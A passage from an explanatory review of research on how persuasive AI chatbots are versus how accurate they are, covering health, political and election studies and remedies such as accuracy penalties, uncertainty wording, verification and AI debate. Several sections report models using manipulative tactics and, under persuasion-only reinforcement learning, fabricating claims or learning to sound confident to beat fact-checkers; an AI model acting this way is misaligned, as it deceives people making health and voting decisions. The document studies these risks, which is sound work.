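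On public policy, both versions of the model strengthened or reversed more people's opinions than the cards did, and persuaded more people to sign a petition. They did not significantly increase donations to a campaign group, which was also invented. On health, the results were much less consistent. The version with manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, while the version without them strengthened existing preferences less often. Neither version significantly changed how many people paid for a supplement or asked for advice.

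One possible reason is that Gemini's safeguards made its arguments about health dull. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on supplements than on policy or finance. The supplement cards were also unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews by people who had tried the product, whereas the policy cards summarised opinions supposedly found through a web search. A model could therefore do equally well on both subjects and still appear weaker on health because the cards it was compared with were more persuasive.

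Participants in India differed from those in the US and the UK on nearly every measure. On health and policy, their beliefs strengthened less often, but they were more willing to sign, pay or ask for advice. These comparisons show how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much more effective the model was than the cards. The differences may partly reflect how people in each country respond to online experiments.

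The study cannot show whether the persuasive conversations were also accurate. The supplements did not exist, so there was no evidence for checking claims about how well they worked. Inventing them was a sensible way to avoid harming participants, but it also meant that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of the product, which protects people when they ask about a real medicine. The policies were real, but the researchers counted manipulative tactics in those conversations, not false claims.

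### Learning about politics

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations with chatbots and found that 89.5% of users' political messages involved looking for information, writing or working with documents. An experiment on what people learn from a chatbot is therefore closer to everyday use than one in which the chatbot is told to persuade them.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in which 1,147 people in the UK were asked to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with eight true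 and eight false statements. The two subjects each participant did not research served as a comparison.

Chatbot users and search engine users both became better informed. Chatbot users' belief in true statements rose by 0.13 points and their belief in false ones fell by 0.18, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for search engine users. These changes are small, given that participants already rated true statements about one point higher than false ones. Chatbot users also finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8.

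The study's title claims slightly more than the data support. Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to treat a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 in their statistical model as negligible. They estimated the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. They count this as support for equivalence because the plausible range contains the negligible one, but to establish equivalence, the plausible range would have to fit inside the negligible one. Researching a subject at all had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so a moderate advantage for either method remains possible. The study does provide fairly strong evidence that the chatbots did not leave people much worse informed than a search engine would have.

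In a second experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the participant already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. This seems to conflict with the large persuasive effects in the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a model that argues for each side equally often may move some people towards a true statement and others away from it, and these effects will offset each other in the average. Participants also had a research task to complete, which may have made them harder to persuade.

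The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* explains the original worry that a chatbot gives one fluent answer, which could be narrow or wrong, instead of listing many sources as a search engine does. The experiment suggests that this difference did not much reduce participants' knowledge. However, none of the chatbots tested could search the web, as newer ones can. Many search engines also now put an AI summary above their results, so a comparison today would partly be between two AI systems.

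Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues in the previous four weeks. Of the people who used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the information was accurate, but the researchers could not check this from the survey.

### Election rumours

Researchers can also prepare accurate content in advance and have a chatbot deliver it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested this in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026). Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and explaining what is wrong with it before they meet it in full. The researchers had GPT-4o write articles against rumours about votes by noncitizens or dead people on the electoral roll. About nine in ten participants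 discussed the material with a chatbot and the rest read it as an article. A comparison group received AI-written material on other voting topics. All 5,432 participants, who were registered voters, then read published articles that spread the rumours.

Agreement with the rumours, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.32 points lower in the group that received the warning. People who did not receive it moved 0.19 points towards the rumours after reading about them, while those who did moved 0.13 points away. About a week later, after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points among the 4,385 people who answered again. The chatbot was not clearly better than the article, but so few people were assigned to the article that the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

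The warning also raised trust in the national election by 0.16 points out of 10, but after the election this effect was too small to distinguish from zero. By then Donald Trump had won, and Republicans' trust in the election had risen by far more than the warning had raised it. News that changes trust this much can hide the effect of a conversation.

The warning reduced belief in rumours on the topic it did not cover by 0.48 points, more than it reduced belief in the rumours it did cover. Linegar and colleagues regard this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it could also be a general reluctance to believe bad news about elections. Participants rated false rumours but no true reports of problems, so the experiment cannot show whether people judged such claims better or simply doubted them all. The UK knowledge experiment could distinguish the two because it included both true and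 false statements.

### Acting on a chatbot's health advice

Outside experiments, the evidence on behaviour comes from self-reports in surveys. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of more than 5,500 US adults conducted for West Health and Gallup in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. In the same group, 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, and 46% felt more confident when talking to a provider. Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of the information.

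Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit. This is the survey's best-known number, but it is a projection and does not fit the other figures. According to West Health (2026), the 25% of adults who have used AI for health information amount to about 66 million people. Even if all of them had used it in the past month, 14% of recent users would be about 9 million people. A total of 14 million would require 100 million recent users. The 14% figure is safer to cite because it is what people reported.

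In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health said they did not follow up with a professional, as did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health. Since 29% of adults had asked about physical health in the past year, about 12% of all adults asked about it and did not follow up. Many of them may not have needed to, for example if they had a mild cold, and some people could not have seen a doctor anyway. About one in five users gave the cost of care as a major reason for turning to AI.

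A smaller survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), suggests that people are less likely to act on a chatbot's advice than on other online information. Only 63 of the 297 respondents had used a chatbot for health information. Nearly half of these users had followed its advice, and about a fifth had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The lower rate of checking may not reflect blind trust, since users were also less likely to follow the advice. With only 63 chatbot users, the percentages are imprecise, and habits may have changed since the survey.

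None of these surveys recorded whether the advice was right, so their results don't show whether a decision to stay at home was sensible or dangerous. They also rely on people to judge what caused their own behaviour, and a person who says a chatbot led them to skip an appointment may already have been looking for a reason to skip it.

### From one conversation to a whole population

To estimate how chatbots affect the public, researchers have to combine the effect of a conversation with how many people have one, how long the effect lasts and what those people would otherwise have read. In simplified form:

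change in average public belief = share of people who use the chatbot × (effect of its answer − effect of the alternative) × share of the effect that lasts

In the US trial, talking to a chatbot about the HPV vaccine raised parents' intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points compared with reading nothing. If 30% of American parents had a similar conversation, the average among all parents would rise by 2.9 points. If those parents would otherwise have read the CDC brochure, the gain would be only 0.5 points, which was not distinguishable from zero in the trial. If 40% of the effect lasted, the two figures would shrink to 1.2 and 0.2 points. The trial measured the effects of the conversation and the brochure, but the share of parents reached, what they would otherwise have read and how much of the effect lasts are assumptions. Changing them alters the result more than any plausible improvement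 in the chatbot would.

Small shifts can still matter if they go the same way. In an electorate of a million, the 13% of voters in the UK survey would be 130,000 people. If chatbots shifted a net one in fifty of them to the same candidate, that candidate would gain 2,600 votes, enough to decide a close race. If different chatbots moved voters towards different candidates, much of the effect would cancel out. In the UK knowledge experiment, research moved people's political opinions somewhat in a progressive direction, but by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine, so replacing one with the other would have had little net effect on opinion.

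When many people rely on the same model, a single error can mislead all of them. If a thousand people each ask a different adviser a question, and each adviser independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will rarely fall outside the range from 36 to 64. If they all ask a single chatbot that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5% chance that everybody is misled and a 95% chance that nobody is. The average is 50 in both cases, but relying on one chatbot makes a much larger mistake more likely, such as a whole district hearing the wrong registration deadline.

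Real chatbots fall between these extremes because their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. Using several chatbots may not help much, since they can share an error, as all four did on a chickenpox question in the Polish vaccine test. People who compare answers with their friends may take agreement as confirmation. If a chatbot gives many users the same wrong answer, its developer can correct it for all future users at once, but those who have already received the answer may never hear of the correction.

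Outsiders also have little chance to correct errors in private answers. Researchers can test a chatbot with their own questions, but they cannot see what it told a particular voter or patient unless that person or the company shares the conversation. Social media has the advantage that posts can be corrected publicly, although correction often fails. KFF (2026) found in June that 31% of US adults turned to social media for health information at least monthly, about the same share as used chatbots.

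The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Even a fairly accurate answer may be a loss for someone who would have read a good leaflet or seen a doctor, but an improvement for someone who would have relied on a forum or had no help at all. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use has grown most among first-time users and people aged 45 and over, and that trust is slightly higher among people without regular access to care. If so, an average effect measured in young, well-insured users could miss both the largest benefits and the worst harms.

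No experiment has measured the effect of chatbots on a whole country's beliefs, and surveys over time cannot separate it from other changes. The Chinese vaccine trial offers a partial model because Hou and colleagues assigned whole school classes instead of individual parents, so the result could include any effect of parents discussing the chatbot's answers with one another. Assigning whole towns or clinics, and checking the chatbot's answers as well as people's behaviour, would come closer to measuring what the public gains or loses.

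## Ways to make persuasiveness follow accuracy

If pressure to persuade makes chatbots inaccurate, developers can address this in training. If true claims already persuade better, it may be enough to stop models from inventing evidence, or to have an opponent challenge each claim. But if readers respond mainly to style, they will go on accepting whatever mistakes remain, so chatbots have to state their uncertainty or readers have to change how they read the answers. Any remedy should lead people to believe fewer wrong answers without also believing fewer right ones.

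General suspicion of chatbots doesn't make persuasiveness follow accuracy. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Among a thousand people with one question each, the warning would stop 10 from accepting a wrong answer and 90 from accepting a right one.

### Rewarding and requiring accuracy

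*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. When the reward depended only on persuasion, bad behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially. The reward favoured strategies associated with large shifts in belief, whether or not they were honest. Some of the fabrication came from deception and some from ordinary error.

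A reward can take account of accuracy as well. In its simplest form:

reward = change in belief − penalty × number of false claims

In the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. If a claim adds that much whether or not it is true, a model rewarded only for persuasion gains from every claim it adds. With a penalty of 3 points for each false claim, a claim with a 20% chance of being false would gain 0.3 points but lose 0.6 on average, so the model would score higher by leaving it out. It should include only claims with less than a 10% chance of being false. A much larger penalty would produce a chatbot that says very little.

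The paper's own remedy combined a reward that accounted for conduct with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model. Together these could improve both conduct and persuasiveness, even in smaller models. This fits the UK result that one kind of fine-tuning made models more accurate and about equally persuasive. But a penalty for false claims depends on the fact-checker that counts them. If the checker misses confident falsehoods, training will teach the model to sound confident. Counting false claims also won't detect a misleading selection of true ones.

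Instructing a chatbot to be truthful is easier than retraining it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments weakened its case for conspiracy theories much more than its case against them. Few remedies tie persuasiveness to accuracy so clearly. However, whoever runs the chatbot writes the instruction, and someone who wants to mislead people will leave it out. The instruction also can't correct a mistake that the model doesn't recognise. A model that has learned the wrong interval between two vaccine doses will still give that interval when told to be truthful.

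### Saying when an answer is doubtful

Readers could be more selective if chatbots signaled which answers were likely to be wrong. In a 2024 experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. The researchers opened some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" for one group, and with impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" for another.

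People who saw no such phrases got 63.9% of the questions right. The first-person version raised this to 72.8%. The impersonal version raised it to 67.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, though they might not have if the AI had been right more than half the time.

How much people rely on an answer depends on the exact words it uses to express confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with each of several dozen phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". It was 68% for "I'm fairly sure" but only 52% for "I'm pretty sure", though most people would call the two synonyms. Developers therefore can't assume that readers will take a phrase to mean the probability it was meant to express. Hedging too much is also a danger, because at a 4% rate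 people would ignore nearly every right answer. The medical answers lost far less support when hedged, perhaps because readers also saw an explanation and links.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested ways to show an AI's uncertainty without relying on wording, such as numerical scores. The participants were 192 US graduates with no medical job, and the study again used eight medical questions, four of which the AI answered correctly. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. A comparison group saw the same answers without any of these.

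The table shows how each method changed the share of right and wrong AI answers that people accepted. A method that passes the test would have a figure near zero in the first column and clearly below zero in the second. The first two rows come from the 2024 experiment and compare hedged answers with unhedged ones that the same group saw. The other rows compare each group with people who saw no uncertainty.

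| How the answer showed uncertainty | Right answers accepted (points) | Wrong answers accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | −3.0 | −8.4 |
| "It's not clear, but" | −11.7 | −15.2 |
| One score for the answer | −6.1 | +3.4 |
| A score for each step | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Doubtful words shaded | +5.9 | +5.6 |

Only the first-person phrase comes close to making persuasiveness follow accuracy, and the breakdown by right and wrong answers in that experiment was exploratory. The impersonal phrase reduced acceptance of right answers almost as much as acceptance of wrong ones. Shading made people accept more of both, possibly because it made the answer look carefully examined. None of the numerical displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups.

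One reason is that the model supplied the scores, and models are often confident when they are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such cases because real systems produce them. Stated uncertainty can only be as informative as the estimate behind it. However, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

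Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" succeeded in the 2024 experiment even though they were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. They may have worked by making people check other sources. Participants who saw the hedges said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less, apparently because it made them feel the checking had already been done. They clicked a link for 31.8% of their answers, compared with 55.7% without the diagram, and ran fewer searches.

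People who saw the first-person phrases were also less inclined to use the system in future. They rated their willingness to depend on it at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. Developers that compete for users therefore have a commercial reason to leave hedges out.

### Judging first and checking afterwards

Another approach is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In the skin disease study by Xu and colleagues, this made physicians defer less to the AI but did not make them more accurate, and Columbia DBMI reports that lay people also deferred less. However, a patient who has never heard of the disease can only guess, so their first answer gives them little to compare with the AI's.

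Readers need less knowledge of their own to check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult general-knowledge questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Even when checking was easy, the chatbot's accuracy made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more checked less and were more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected right and wrong answers alike.

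Prompting people to check particular answers could help persuasiveness follow accuracy, if something can pick out the doubtful ones. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a single uncertainty score that did this to some extent. People said they had searched the internet for 51.2% of the AI's wrong answers and 39.7% of its right ones, but this did not make their final answers more accurate. Liao and Sundar's verification button made people doubt false health claims, but their experiment could not show whether it would also confirm good advice.

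Checking a chatbot's answer can also fail. Yazan and colleagues found that visiting more websites did not predict accuracy, while consulting another AI did. But most of that benefit came from accepting right answers, and when the first chatbot was wrong, consulting a second one made no clear difference. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results were confusing or contradictory, which made the experiment an unusually hard test of web search. Someone checking a voting deadline on a state's own website should do much better. The researchers also cite five earlier experiments on news, in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

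Knowing how chatbots work seems more promising. Participants who reported more familiarity with AI answered correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong, and they were not clearly less accurate when it was right. This is only a correlation, so it does not show that a course on chatbots would have the same effect. Jones and colleagues showed that feedback on past answers also makes people more careful, but patients and voters seldom get it in time.

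### Practising against misinformation

Like a vaccine, inoculation first exposes people to a weak form of a misleading argument, which they practise refuting so that a stronger form will persuade them less. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a chatbot that posed as a doubter and led people to refute four misconceptions about a subject. They recruited 65 people and analysed results from 61.

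Each participant completed four lessons, one each on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene, and protecting nature. They prepared with the chatbot in one lesson, read a factual essay in another, wrote their own refutations in a third, and had no preparation in the fourth. They then read a persuasive essay that argued against the truth. They rated how certain they were of a true statement on a 15-point scale before the preparation, after it, and after the misleading essay.

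| Preparation | Change after the misleading essay | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The chatbot did best in the first column, where it was clearly better than no preparation but not clearly better than reading or writing. It came out ahead of both in an analysis that adjusted for how easily each person was misled without preparation. Reading did best in the second column, although no two methods differed by a statistically significant amount.

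The two columns are hard to reconcile. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot's preparation, so a later fall of 0.50 should have left people about a quarter of a point below where they started, not 1.35 points below. Szabó and colleagues removed outliers before the analysis, probably different ones for each measure, which may explain the mismatch. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics, no method was reliably better than doing nothing. The estimated benefit was 0.32 points for the chatbot and 0.45 for reading.

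The experiment may have understated the benefit, because participants read the misleading essay immediately after the preparation, and inoculation usually works better after a delay. A more basic problem is that every statement participants defended was true and every essay against it was misleading, so the experiment cannot show whether the practice helped them resist misleading arguments specifically or made them stubborn about everything. The trial of warnings about election rumours by Linegar and colleagues left the same question open.

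### Two models on opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. A persuader with no opponent benefits from any claim the reader can't check. In a debate, a false claim is risky because an opponent who knows the subject has a reason to expose it. If exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one, the side arguing for the correct answer should gain more from skilful argument.

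Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debate between two AI models helps judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they have not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single model that argued for a right or wrong answer, and 60% with no help. In further tests with AI judges, the researchers made the models more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. This made the judges more accurate when two models debated and less accurate when only one argued.

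So the same increase in persuasiveness can help or harm, depending on whether anyone argues back. But unlike patients, the judges had a question that the story settled, and software marked for them whether each quotation really appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues showed that having an opponent can favor the true answer when some of the evidence is easy to verify.

COVID-19 is a harder case because people have strong opinions about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each judgement followed either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. Both formats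 lasted three rounds, and the models had sources to cite.

| Judges' views | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Among mainstream judges, debate protected people from bad arguments better than a single adviser did, without making them harder to correct. The reported percentages imply that debate corrected about 43% of the answers that were wrong at first, and the adviser corrected 42%. But debate overturned only 13% of the answers that were right at first, compared with 36% for the adviser.

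The results are weaker for people who began with mistaken beliefs. Sceptical judges ended 4.7 points more accurate after a debate than after a single adviser, but this difference could be due to chance, and more than half of it existed before the arguments began. Among judges of either outlook who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, debate corrected 33.3% and the single adviser corrected 41.9%. That difference was not significant either, but it gives no evidence that debate is especially good at correcting people who are confident in a wrong answer.

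The comparison also favors debate because the single adviser was right only about half the time. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, one that was right 70% of the time would make them about as accurate as they were after debates, when they were right 70.1% of the time. One that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy to 79%.

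Debate is therefore most useful when a single chatbot would be unreliable or have a reason to mislead. On a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, debate makes one chatbot argue for a falsehood that would otherwise have no advocate. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment also averaged about 11 minutes for one claim, and few people would spend that long on each statement in a chatbot's answer.

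Evidence from other kinds of debate is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured, although they could produce better arguments when arguing for the other side. Being more persuasive for a favoured position helps judges reach the right answer only if that position is correct. Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on coding and reasoning problems, with debaters choosing their own positions. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible. Two chatbots that had learned the same outdated vaccine schedule could mislead a parent in this way.

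Whether debate helps also depends on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared a single adviser with two forms of debate and with group discussion, including groups of one person and two models. As its title indicates, debate helped people in a way that it did not help weaker models. Rahman and colleagues, however, found that AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time on the COVID-19 claims, more often than the human judges. They used only AI judges for the climate change claims, so those results do not show whether debate would help people who doubt climate science.

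### Warnings, tests and rules

Developers' most visible measure is a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The notice is the same beside every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt, and people often accept wrong answers despite it. Warnings inside medical answers have become much rarer since 2022, and the chatbots in the BMJ Open audit gave few. If those warnings were equally general, readers may have lost little as they became rarer. Xu, who led the skin disease study, wants more selective warnings. He told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes say plainly that people should not rely heavily on its answer. He would also have it prepare patients for an appointment by giving them a note of their symptoms, what remains uncertain and what to ask, instead of a diagnosis to defend.

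Developers disagree about how closely to monitor persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its policy on severe harms, the Preparedness Framework, leaving it to be handled under other rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, and Akbulut and colleagues published nine of the company's experiments on the subject in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute has helped run some of the largest studies of political persuasion.

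None of this work has yet applied the test to health answers. The Google DeepMind experiments used invented supplements, and the UK study concerned political positions. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, does test health answers. It marks models' replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors, which can catch omissions as well as errors. But no readers take part, so a high score does not show that people would believe the good answers and reject the bad ones.

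The law covers only part of the problem. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot built to frighten patients into buying a useless treatment, but probably not one that gives the wrong dose by mistake in a warm, confident tone.
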